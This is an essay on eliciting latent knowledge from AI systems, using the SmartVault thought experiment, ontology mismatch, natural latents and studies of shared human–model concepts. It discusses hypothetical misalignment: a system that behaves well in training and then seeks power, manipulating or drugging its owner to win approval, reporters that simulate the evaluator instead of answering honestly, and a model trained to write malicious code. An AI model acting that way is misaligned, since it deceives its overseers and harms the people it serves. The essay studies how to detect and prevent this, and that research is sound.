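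This works only under certain assumptions, most of which Christiano and colleagues state. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe while the system pursues complicated plans for gaining influence. People must also accept a future in which AI systems do little more than the basics until humans have made up their minds. And both the people and the system must be able to reason about their situation at least as well as Christiano and colleagues do in the 2021 report. Chance complicates the scheme because the person then has to choose among probabilities of different successors. A separate danger, outside the scheme, is that a system trained on the resulting scores might behave well during training and seek power afterwards.

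Small errors could accumulate along the series. If each choice of a successor carried an independent 1% risk of a serious wrong turn, a series of 100 choices would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding one. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live with this risk, because what they do today affects who will make their decisions tomorrow. That is partly right, but people have not so far made those choices with a powerful system selecting the futures they can choose from.

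### Influence on the people who decide

Subtle influence is harder to detect with narrow questions. They can reveal that the people on camera are dead, but not whether events are random or part of a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. They therefore wouldn't expose the advertisement that slowly makes its viewer enthusiastic about paperclips, because he is safe, well fed and thinking hard about what he wants.

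Christiano and colleagues propose averaging his verdict with those he would have reached after seeing other advertisements. This remedy relies on such influence being rare unless someone selects for it. To take the average, the AI system has to consider what else the marketer might have shown him. If it doesn't know that such marketers exist, it can't protect him. If it knows of them only in general terms, it would have to estimate the effects of advertisements it has never examined. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible, but far from certain, that it could do so.

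The AI system could also manipulate the owner, for example by drugging her. Making her delighted with whatever she finds tomorrow may be easier than protecting her diamond, and a search that scored each future by the opinions of the people in it would favour manipulating her. Christiano and colleagues propose that people from one possible future should judge another. The owner from a future in which the system left her alone could judge the future in which it drugged her, using honest answers about what happened there, so drugging her would not improve the score. However, the judge's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the future she is judging, which Christiano and colleagues count among several serious complications.

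Averaging gives the wrong result in another of their examples. Suppose that any unusual atmosphere drives people mad, too gradually for an observer to notice. Most of the gas mixtures that the system might consider would have this effect, so the average verdict would come from people who have gone mad, and the sane verdict would look like the product of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. They don't want the system to rely on whatever would have happened without its help, because other people might be doing the manipulating.

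The system would thus have to discount an unusual verdict in the advertisement case but trust one in the atmosphere case. To tell the two apart, it must know whether the verdict depends on a condition people need for clear thinking or on someone's careful selection. Christiano and colleagues expect fairly simple, cautious reasoning to be enough in the atmosphere case, since no opponent is choosing the gases.

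Social conditions are more difficult. A society where people can read what they like and argue with their neighbours is also unusual among possible societies, and its members disagree about which of its features are needed for good judgement. Some would ban the advertisement for paperclips, while others would defend the marketer's right to show it. Honest answers to narrow questions could confirm that the newspapers report real events and that the neighbours are not actors. But the system would need some standard for which influences leave people free to think, even though those people had not yet settled the question themselves.

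## When the model's concepts do not correspond to human ones

An honest reporter can tell the owner whether the diamond is in the room only if something in the predictor corresponds to "the diamond" and "the room". The predictor learned to forecast camera footage, and it might do that without dividing the world into diamonds, rooms and thieves. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology mismatch" for a difference between the model's concepts and a person's, and "ontology identification" for the task of working out how the two correspond.

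A predictor might track atoms where people think of solid objects. It might also make long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual wants or believes. Christiano and colleagues are most worried about messier mismatches, in which the model's concepts are neither more detailed nor more abstract than a person's and may have no short description. In 2021 they were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

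The table lists four kinds of case, from the easiest to the hardest.

| How the concepts are related | Example | What an honest reporter could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The human concept is a function of the model's variables | The diamond's location, worked out from a grid of positions | The model's best estimate |
| Several translations fit equally well | "Diamond" as the stone, or as whatever looks like it | Different things under different translations |
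| The human concept has no counterpart | Miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease | At most, whether whatever people were noticing is there |
| The model has a concept of a harm for which people have no word | A slow change in the vault's guards | Nothing, because nobody knows how to ask |

### Finding a human concept among the model's variables

Suppose the predictor records the material at each of a million points in the vault and has no variable for the diamond. A reporter can still find the diamond by looking for a connected region of crystalline carbon of about the right size. The owner's concept of the diamond is then a function of the predictor's variables, and the reporter only has to compute it.

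Christiano and colleagues give a precise example of this mismatch in the Game of Life, where people think in terms of objects and the predictor tracks every cell. One object, D, is a pattern of cells that moves diagonally. The predictor's state is a set of possible histories of the grid, each with a probability. To find the probability that a D is at a given place and time, an honest reporter adds up the probabilities of the histories in which the pattern appears there. If three possible histories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the pattern appears in the first and third, the answer is 0.7.

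Such a function may exist without anyone knowing what it is. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover its rules by ordinary science. But they could watch the code produce video of themselves walking about, and the right correspondence might seem obvious once they found it. Christiano and colleagues aren't satisfied with that hope, because they want to know how people would recognize a correct correspondence in any model.

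They also suggest picking out a concept by a few facts about it. If the predictor thinks in quarks, the owner could describe a diamond as a configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. A search would then look for a function of the quarks that fits these facts. Specifying the concept this way might take less information than a full model of how people think about diamonds, and that would favour an honest reporter over an evaluator simulator. The main difficulty is excluding functions that compute what a person would believe about diamonds, since those could fit the same facts.

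### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Another approach, from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), compares how two models of the world behave. The paper considers an agent that defines its goal in terms of one model and then adopts a better one. For example, an agent may have to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which states meet its goal. A goal defined only by sensor readings would survive the change, but de Blanc rejects this solution because the readings are only a proxy for what people want to happen in the world.

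The method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state.

Write 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The method looks for a translation φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a translation φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it translates into. A good translation should let each model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, applies an action there and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts:

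φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The two models should also predict similar readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. de Blanc measures the remaining differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A search then adjusts both translations to minimize the total divergence.

de Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four places, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five places. The best translation that the search found was as follows.

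| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end of the new corridor has a value of 1 and every other place has a value of 0, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end.

The translation is less accurate for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand at place 2 of the old corridor, the same translation would give a value of 1 to the new place 2 and about 0.5 to the middle of the corridor. Predictions about the middle are also less accurate. An agent that steps right from the new place 3 arrives at place 4, but a prediction made through the old model with de Blanc's matrices gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36 and place 5 a probability of 0.50, because a model with four places cannot represent five places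 separately.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. To use it in the SmartVault, someone would also have to write down the owner's model in this form. Even then, the method can use only the way states behave. Suppose that the owner's model includes a sealed box with the diamond in it and an identical sealed box with a glass copy, and that no available action or sensor distinguishes them. Exchanging the two in the translation leaves the score unchanged, though the owner values one at 1 and the other at 0.

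### When two agents must share a concept

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why goals depend on translation. Wentworth argues that people's values are about the latent variables in their own models, meaning the things a model uses to explain observations but that are not observed directly. The owner wants the diamond to be safe, not just to see a certain image on her screen, and she has never thought about the exact arrangement of atoms she would accept. The pointers problem is to identify which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the ones she cares about.

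Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Natural Latents* (2025), give conditions under which a correspondence must exist. They consider two agents that agree on the probabilities of everything they observe but may explain it with different latent variables. In the simplest version there are two observable parts of the world, such as the views from two cameras on opposite walls of the vault. A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions:

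- Mediation: once an agent knows the variable, one view gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: an agent can work out the variable from either view alone.

Suppose each camera reliably shows whether a stone is on the pedestal, and the other details of the two images, such as specks on the lenses, are unrelated. Then the presence of the stone is a natural latent.

Let L be the owner's variable, which she can read from either camera. Let M be whatever the predictor uses to explain why the two views are related, so that the views are independent once M is known. Then L must be a function of M. For any fixed value of M, the left camera's reading of L is independent of the right camera's, yet the two always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of M allows only one value of L. This holds however strange M is, so the answer to the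 owner's question is somewhere in the predictor.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation. The predictor could use the entire left view as M, since knowing the left view leaves nothing about it uncertain. M then doesn't determine the owner's concept if that concept depends on something the left view doesn't show. M may also leave part of the connection between the views unexplained, and L could record that part. A translation may still exist in such cases, but it isn't guaranteed.

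The guarantee is weakest where the owner needs it. If flawless pictures cover both lenses, neither camera reveals whether the diamond is there, so redundancy fails. The theorems tolerate small errors, but an error that is small on average can fall entirely on the cases that matter. If the cameras are right in 999 cases out of 1,000, a variable for "the cameras will show a stone" translates the owner's concept almost perfectly, even though the one case it gets wrong may be the theft.

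The two observable parts could instead be two halves of the stone, since the hardness and crystal structure of either half reveal what the whole stone is made of. Then "diamond" would be a natural latent whatever the cameras showed. But the theorem would require the predictor and the owner to assign the same probabilities to what is inside stones, and a predictor trained on footage may not represent the insides of stones at all.

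### Translations that make the teacher right

Even if the reporter were guaranteed to translate honestly, that would not determine which translation it uses. Suppose training always produces a reporter with a dictionary that links the owner's words to parts of the predictor's state, and the reporter accurately describes the state according to its dictionary. If the person labelling an episode mistakes a glass copy for the diamond, training favours a dictionary that links "diamond" to the copy, because the label is true under that dictionary but false under one that links "diamond" to the real diamond.

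Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of statements in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation of its words. A reporter could therefore work out what the person would say and then look for an interpretation of the predictor's state that made it true. If the predictor has billions of internal numbers, the reporter has a great many possible interpretations to choose from. It would give the same answers as an evaluator simulator, although each answer would be true under the interpretation it had found.

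Requiring one dictionary for every case rules out interpretations that change between cases, such as "diamond" meaning the glass copy one day and the stone the next. It still allows "diamond" to mean "whatever looks like a diamond on camera" every day, which would match all the labels.

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about human languages in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in a rabbit's existence" by adjusting the rest of the translation to fit. Quine argued that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them the correct one. If he is right, even a complete record of the predictor's internal activity might not yield a single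 correct translation.

However, the owner doesn't need a single correct translation. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of one, so Quine's translations agree on whether the speaker is right to say "gavagai". Similarly, a reporter that took "diamond" to mean "undetached part of a diamond" would still correctly tell her whether her diamond was in the room. The translation "whatever looks like a diamond" is dangerous because a reporter using it would give the wrong answer if a glass copy were on the pedestal.

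Researchers can also do more than Quine's linguist to rule out such a translation, because they can alter the predictor's variables. Changing the variable for a real diamond should change the forecast of what happens when someone drags the stone across a steel plate, while changing a variable for how things look on camera should not. This reply does not refute Quine's view. If two translations fitted every fact about how the predictor works but disagreed about where the diamond was, his challenge would still apply, and the disagreement would matter to the owner.

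### Tying the dictionary to the predictor

The difficulty arises because training rewards the reporter only for agreeing with people, so it doesn't push the reporter to follow the predictor's structure. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. An honest reporter might answer that the diamond is in the room when the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If someone rearranged the predictor, this rule would give meaningless answers. A simulator uses only the variables for the video, so it would still give sensible answers and be penalized.

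A simulator could avoid the penalty by working with only one predictor. It would check a few of the variables in whatever predictor it was given and answer nonsense if they did not match the intended one. It must store a description of the intended predictor to do this, but the description takes little space if that predictor consists of an enormous number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

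Another approach is to look for odd patterns in the reporter's probabilities. Suppose a plan repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory, which looks innocent but starts an attack on the camera. After this step, the predictor gives a 49% probability to successful tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, so it expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. People consider both explanations equally unlikely, so a simulator splits the half evenly, reporting a 25% chance of each. It also reports that the two almost never happen together, because either is enough to explain the image. An honest reporter gives 49% and 1%, without that strong negative correlation. Training could penalize the correlation, though a simulator might learn to disguise it.

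A different approach is to train the reporter on the work of experts who study the insides of neural networks. The experts would explain small parts of the predictor first, then larger ones, and the reporter would learn to continue their work. It would also copy their systematic mistakes, but its training labels would at least depend on how the predictor works.

The experts could also follow the predictor through its training and record when each concept appeared. Some philosophers think that a word's history helps to fix its meaning. "Neptune" refers to the planet it does partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and other people learned it from them. A record of training might similarly show that a variable first developed in response to real diamonds, long before the predictor encountered a copy. This would help only if the variable kept its role as the predictor grew,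 and a sudden reorganization of the predictor's concepts could change that role.

### Human concepts with no counterpart

Friedl and colleagues set mismatched concepts aside in their impossibility theorems. They ask what it would even mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world.

Christiano and colleagues discuss the example of people who blame influenza on miasma and question an AI system that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the system to report that miasma was present, because people use the word to explain a pattern that has a real cause. If a poisoner used the guest list to poison all ten, they would want it to report that miasma was not the cause. But they would not treat a wrong answer about miasma as clear evidence that a method had failed, because the human concept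 is too vague to settle most questions about it.

A model may lack the human idea of what makes something the same object over time. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking a system that describes the world as constantly changing fields whether this is the chair someone was sitting on a minute ago. The right answer is yes, because people use the idea of a lasting chair to explain why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If somebody had secretly swapped it for an identical chair at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair had been there all along. That answer would also be wrong if somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, even if it was debatable whether the result was the same chair.

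Christiano and colleagues' other example is the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its parts over many years. They care about why it looks the same (people who repair ships tend to choose similar parts), but not much about whether it is still the same ship.

The same contrast applies to the diamond. If a thief swaps it for a fake overnight, the owner has lost her diamond by any reasonable translation. But if some process replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over thirty years, there may be no definite answer to whether it is still the same diamond, although the predictor could still honestly report that the atoms were replaced. The replacement probably wouldn't bother a dealer who wants a fine stone, but it might matter a great deal to someone who wants the stone her grandmother wore.

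When an object's present state doesn't settle what it is, its history can. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that makes a strawberry from scratch. People may disagree about whether the product counts as a strawberry, but they can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on back to a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual. The owner could ask for her diamond's history in the same way, back to the day she bought it.

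This requires the predictor to have represented that history. *Is ELK enough?* describes plausible cases in which the diamond's position is unambiguous and can be worked out from the plan, yet some reasonable kinds of predictor would still lead an honest reporter to say that the diamond was in the vault wherever it was. For example, a plan could connect all the sensors to a computer simulation of the vault. The predictor can then forecast the readings by tracking only the simulated diamond. If it does this with the variable that used to track the real diamond, the reporter's dictionary will now match "the diamond" to the simulated one.

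### Whether examples alone could fix a concept

Another argument is that no automatic method could safely identify human concepts from a narrow set of examples. Suppose a method starts from easy cases, which people can label correctly, and finds a rule for answering the same yes-or-no question in harder cases. To be safe, the rule must never return yes when the true answer is no, although it may return no when the true answer is yes. To be useful, it must correctly return yes in at least one case that people could not label.

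If such a method always exists, people can use it repeatedly. Because every yes is correct, they can add the new cases to the labelled set, train another predictor and run the method again. If every round adds at least one case, the process can stop only when it covers all cases, including those far outside ordinary life.

Extending a concept this far requires knowing what people want from it. Suppose a surgical plan turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs work, and a vet who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call it healthy, but it starves because its body cannot use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. To accept the diamond and reject the dog, a method would need information about what people value in each. But the training examples contained only answers to factual questions, so it is hard to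 see where that information would come from.

One objection to the argument is that repeating the process might never cover all cases. Each round might add fewer cases than the one before, so that the total levels off far short of all of them. There might also come a point where no predictor's internal calculations help with the remaining cases. The method could then be safe and useful without ever reaching the strange cases.

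A related objection is that repetition cannot create information. If the original examples leave a question open, a method that adds its own guesses will not settle it. Wrong labels could also accumulate from round to round. A defender of the argument can accept this, because the repetition was meant only to show that the safety guarantee has absurd consequences. The defender can also reply that the original examples might contain more information than they seem to, in which case the rounds would gradually extract it.

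A better reply is that a concept need not cover every case. The reporter could answer "unclear" about the mirror-image dog, and the search could consider only plans for which the answer is clear. Deciding when to answer "unclear" may require some knowledge of what people value, since even harmlessly moving a dog across the room can put it somewhere that no training example did. But a cautious method could reject every plan that changes an animal's chemistry. This would rule out some good plans, and the designers might lose business to less careful competitors, but the method would not need a complete account of what people value about dogs.

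The argument therefore counts against a guarantee that covers every possible case. It is much weaker when an owner wants to know whether there is a picture in front of a camera, because answering that question hardly requires extending the concept of a diamond.

### Harms for which people have no word

In the remaining kind of case, the model has a concept that people lack. Suppose that the SmartVault gradually changes the guards' shifts, the lighting and the messages they receive. To forecast the guards' behaviour months ahead, the predictor learns a variable for a pattern in what they notice and ignore. The guards sleep well, keep their friends and say they are content. No combination of "bored", "tired" and "lonely" matches the pattern. But if they learned to recognize it in themselves, they would say that they had lost something because of the job.

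People can ask about a familiar harm even when its cause is unfamiliar. Those who had never heard of radiation could still have asked whether a glowing rock would make them ill. In this case, the owner can ask whether the guards are ill or unhappy, but the truthful answer is no. Christiano and colleagues accept that their approach leaves out events that people have no way to ask about.

It is debatable whether the SmartVault has failed here. On one view, there is no determinate failure, because a proxy failure requires a stronger evaluator who would overrule the weaker one, and everyone who hears all the facts they can understand approves of the new routine. The predictor has many variables that people have no words for, including some for how dust settles on the floor, and the lack of a word doesn't make a variable represent a harm.

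This position also covers cases where more than one translation fits. The plan failed if the owner would object under every translation that fits, as she would to the picture in front of the camera. If she would object under only some of them, as she might if someone had slowly replaced the diamond's atoms, there is no fact about whether the plan failed.

The history of the term "sexual harassment" makes this position harder to accept. The term came into use in the 1970s, and women whose employers had harassed them before then had no common name for what had happened. It would be strange to say that nothing had determinately gone wrong until the name existed. Someone who takes this seriously may hold that the guards have suffered a real failure that nobody can yet state, because the harm is what happened to them and a word would only let people report it.

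However, the historical example supports this less than it seems to. Those women could already say that they were frightened or humiliated, so an evaluator who listened to them could have objected using familiar concepts. The guards have no such complaint. Anyone who says the guards were still harmed needs a way to distinguish their case from that of the dust on the floor, and appealing to facts that nobody can state doesn't provide one.

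The third position is that whether something is a failure depends on what people would judge after learning the concept. If the guards learned to recognize the pattern and then objected to the routine, their later judgement would overrule the earlier one. This extends the idea of an informed human evaluator to someone who has learned new concepts as well as new facts. It also distinguishes the guards' case from the dust case, because people who learned the predictor's concepts for dust would presumably not object to anything.

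But teaching a concept can change people as well as inform them. A course that taught the guards to see every quiet evening as a loss might make them object to a job that had done them no harm. The owner also can't agree in advance that the concept matters, because she doesn't yet understand it, whereas she already knows it would matter if her diamond were gone. She could instead agree in advance on tests of the teaching. One test could be whether the concept helps people predict something they couldn't predict before, such as which guards will later regret taking the job. Another could be whether people who learned it from different teachers, including one who thought the routine harmless, reach similar judgements.

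With tests like these, the third position seems the best of the three wherever people can learn the concept, because it defines what would count as finding the failure. It also allows for cases with no answer. If two equally fair courses left the guards with opposite judgements, there would be no determinate failure for the owner to discover. If the concept was too complicated for any human to learn, the third position would not settle the matter, and the dispute between the other two would remain. The owner could still reject the routine because the guards' contentment had come about in an unusual way, but she would be acting out of caution, without knowing of any harm. Experiments could help settle how often people can learn a model's concepts.

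## Evidence on whether people and models can share concepts

If the vault's guards could learn the concept that the predictor uses for the change in them, they could judge the new routine for themselves, and a human evaluator could again detect the failure. Research on shared concepts is most relevant to the guards' case when the concept was new to the participants, the researchers tested them on cases they had not seen, and the researchers could check the answers without relying on the model.

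### Teaching chess grandmasters

The most closely related study is about chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In each position, the search finds the line of play it rates highest, along with inferior lines. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, given by a vector v. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the best line and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of an inferior one, they looked for a v such that

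v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Whatever v measures is then at least as strong throughout the line that AlphaZero chose. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the non-zero vectors that satisfy this condition, the method favours one with few non-zero entries, to try to isolate a single idea. The researchers concentrated on positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because those positions were likely to involve ideas it had learned late.

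They then filtered the candidates for concepts that were teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an early version of AlphaZero on some positions involving the concept and testing it on others. They chose a version that rarely picked the final version's move in those positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. They tested whether a concept was new by trying to reconstruct its vector from the main directions in the network's activations on human games, and again from those on AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. At these rates, fewer than 20 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

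Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
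| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, results this uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

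In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

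The evidence is mixed on whether such ideas were new to people. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but the grandmasters called some of the moves new or unnatural. The novelty filter is also limited because it measures what is missing from AlphaZero's representations of a sample of human games, and a player may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

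The gains could also have come from players starting to look for strange moves after seeing a dozen strange solutions. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players this strong are less prone to it. As a control, they trained an early version of AlphaZero on random positions, and it learned much less than from positions chosen to illustrate a concept, but they ran no such control with the grandmasters. With four players, each of whom saw different concepts, the study is a proof of concept, as the researchers say.

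The researchers counted a puzzle as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move. The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that some players mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, and that one grandmaster objected to one of AlphaZero's moves. In chess, people can settle such a disagreement without relying on AlphaZero, by running a deeper search with a different program or by playing many games from the position and counting the wins.

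The SmartVault's owner has no outcome like a won game to check a concept against. If the guards learned to sort recordings as the predictor does, she would know that they agreed with the predictor, but not whether the pattern it tracks is bad for the guards. She could not learn that from correct forecasts of which guards will regret the job, either.

The grandmasters had two other advantages. They could see the entire board, so they lacked only an idea, whereas someone watching a flawless picture of the diamond also doesn't know whether the diamond is there. They also studied only concepts that had been filtered for being easy to teach. A chess player can be content with whatever a program can teach, but the owner needs the concept that bears on her vault, which might be among the 97.6% that the filter removed.

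### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples and had no name for what they had learned, which would make it hard to discuss or ask about. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for concepts that models have and people lack, and for human concepts that people want to teach to models. A word is quicker to use than a paragraph of description, and it combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

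A new word also discourages people from assuming that a model's concept is the same as one of their own. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model whose activity largely matched whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new name would have reminded people that the unit probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

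The researchers tried a simple way to teach a model such a word. They added the word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the word, until prompts containing it produced the intended kind of answer. One word was meant to make answers more varied. Without it, Google's Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. With the word in the prompt, its guesses were much more varied.

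Variety is a human concept, and only one of the three experiments went the other way, from the model to people. In that experiment, Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to each question. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but it refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely not "good". Its average ratings for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

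A person can learn from this that Gemma tends to rate refusals low. But the researchers did not test whether anyone who had seen such answers could predict Gemma's rating of a new one. Gemma's ratings are the right standard for what Gemma counts as good, but they don't show whether an answer is good.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, extended the method using a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They trained new words for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, putting one of these words in a prompt moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples.

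They then asked Gemma what each new word meant, although its training had included no explanation of the words. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. Long descriptions produced 83% of the change on average, and the first one-word synonym Gemma offered produced 25%.

This check can pass a synonym whose meaning no English speaker would guess. For the word that meant a single-sentence answer, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models treated "lack" as meaning something like brevity. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

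A fluent description can mislead people too. Gemma said the word for wrong answers produced truncated sentences, missing words or random characters, and compared these responses to a shrug. It did not say that the answers were false. Yet when the researchers put a long description of this word into the prompt, the answers were even more wrong than the training examples. The check therefore shows whether a description works on a model. To find out whether it works on people, researchers would have to test whether people can use it to recognize new examples.

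None of the seven concepts was new to people. The least familiar concept in the study was a separate one, being more probable according to a stronger Gemini model. People can define that concept but have no everyday word for it. The researchers trained a word for it together with words for short answers and for answers containing numbers, and could then ask for combinations of the three. Showing Gemma examples in the prompt did not reliably produce the same effect. These results are about controlling the model, and a person could use the new word successfully without knowing what makes Gemini assign an answer a higher probability.

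### Whether networks converge on the same representations

If models came to share human concepts as they improved, people would seldom need new words. Chess provides some evidence that they do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although the model had never seen a human game. So the overlap does not depend on learning from people, which is encouraging for a predictor that has learned only from camera footage.

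In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a much broader claim that increasingly capable models converge on one shared representation of the world, even if they differ in design or some learn from images and others from text. Much of the evidence comes from comparing which inputs each model represents as similar. Suppose two networks process the same 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, researchers list the ten others that each network represents most similarly. If the two lists share six photographs, the overlap is 60%, while unrelated lists would overlap by about 1% on average.

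Other measures compare the overall arrangement of all the photographs, and these can rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two. First, the score that unrelated representations get by chance depends on how wide the networks are. Second, researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, so the best score is partly luck. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the inputs, so that any remaining match was accidental, and compared the real scores with the shuffled ones. After this correction, agreement on the overall arrangement largely stopped growing with model size, while agreement on neighbours still grew. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds, from the same work, that models increasingly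 agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

The dispute is unresolved. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend, so the models may be converging on an overall arrangement after all. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that some of the apparent alignment may come from accidental correlations rather than from representing the same things.

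*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a contrary result for language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' representations were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. They were also most alike on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. Networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about the world, were more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity must come from the models' shared design.

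All these studies compare networks with one another, so they can't show that people share the concepts. Two predictors might both have a variable for the pattern in the guards, but that wouldn't help an owner who had no idea what the pattern was. Agreement that is high on average can also fail in rare cases, as it can for natural latents. Two networks could give nearly all of the 1,000 photographs the same neighbours and still disagree about the one with a picture in front of the lens.

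Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines outperform people, because people would then lack the concepts that the better performance depends on. Researchers found both familiar and unfamiliar chess concepts in AlphaZero, which gives some support to this view and some to the opposite one. The vault's predictor could likewise have an ordinary concept of a diamond and a strange concept of the guards.

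### Representations that a model can put into words

A language model might be able to name some of its concepts without any new vocabulary. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way of finding them, which they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the model's activations at one layer would affect the words it produces then and later. For layer ℓ, they compute

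J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Here h_ℓ is the model's internal state at that layer, h_final is the state used to predict its next word, and E is an average over positions in 1,000 varied prompts. Multiplying a new internal state by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. Averaging makes these scores reflect what the model is generally disposed to output rather than what it is about to output.

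The highest-scoring words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers could check that result independently because they knew the purpose of the training. The lens gives its results in words that people already use, so none of these concepts were new to people.

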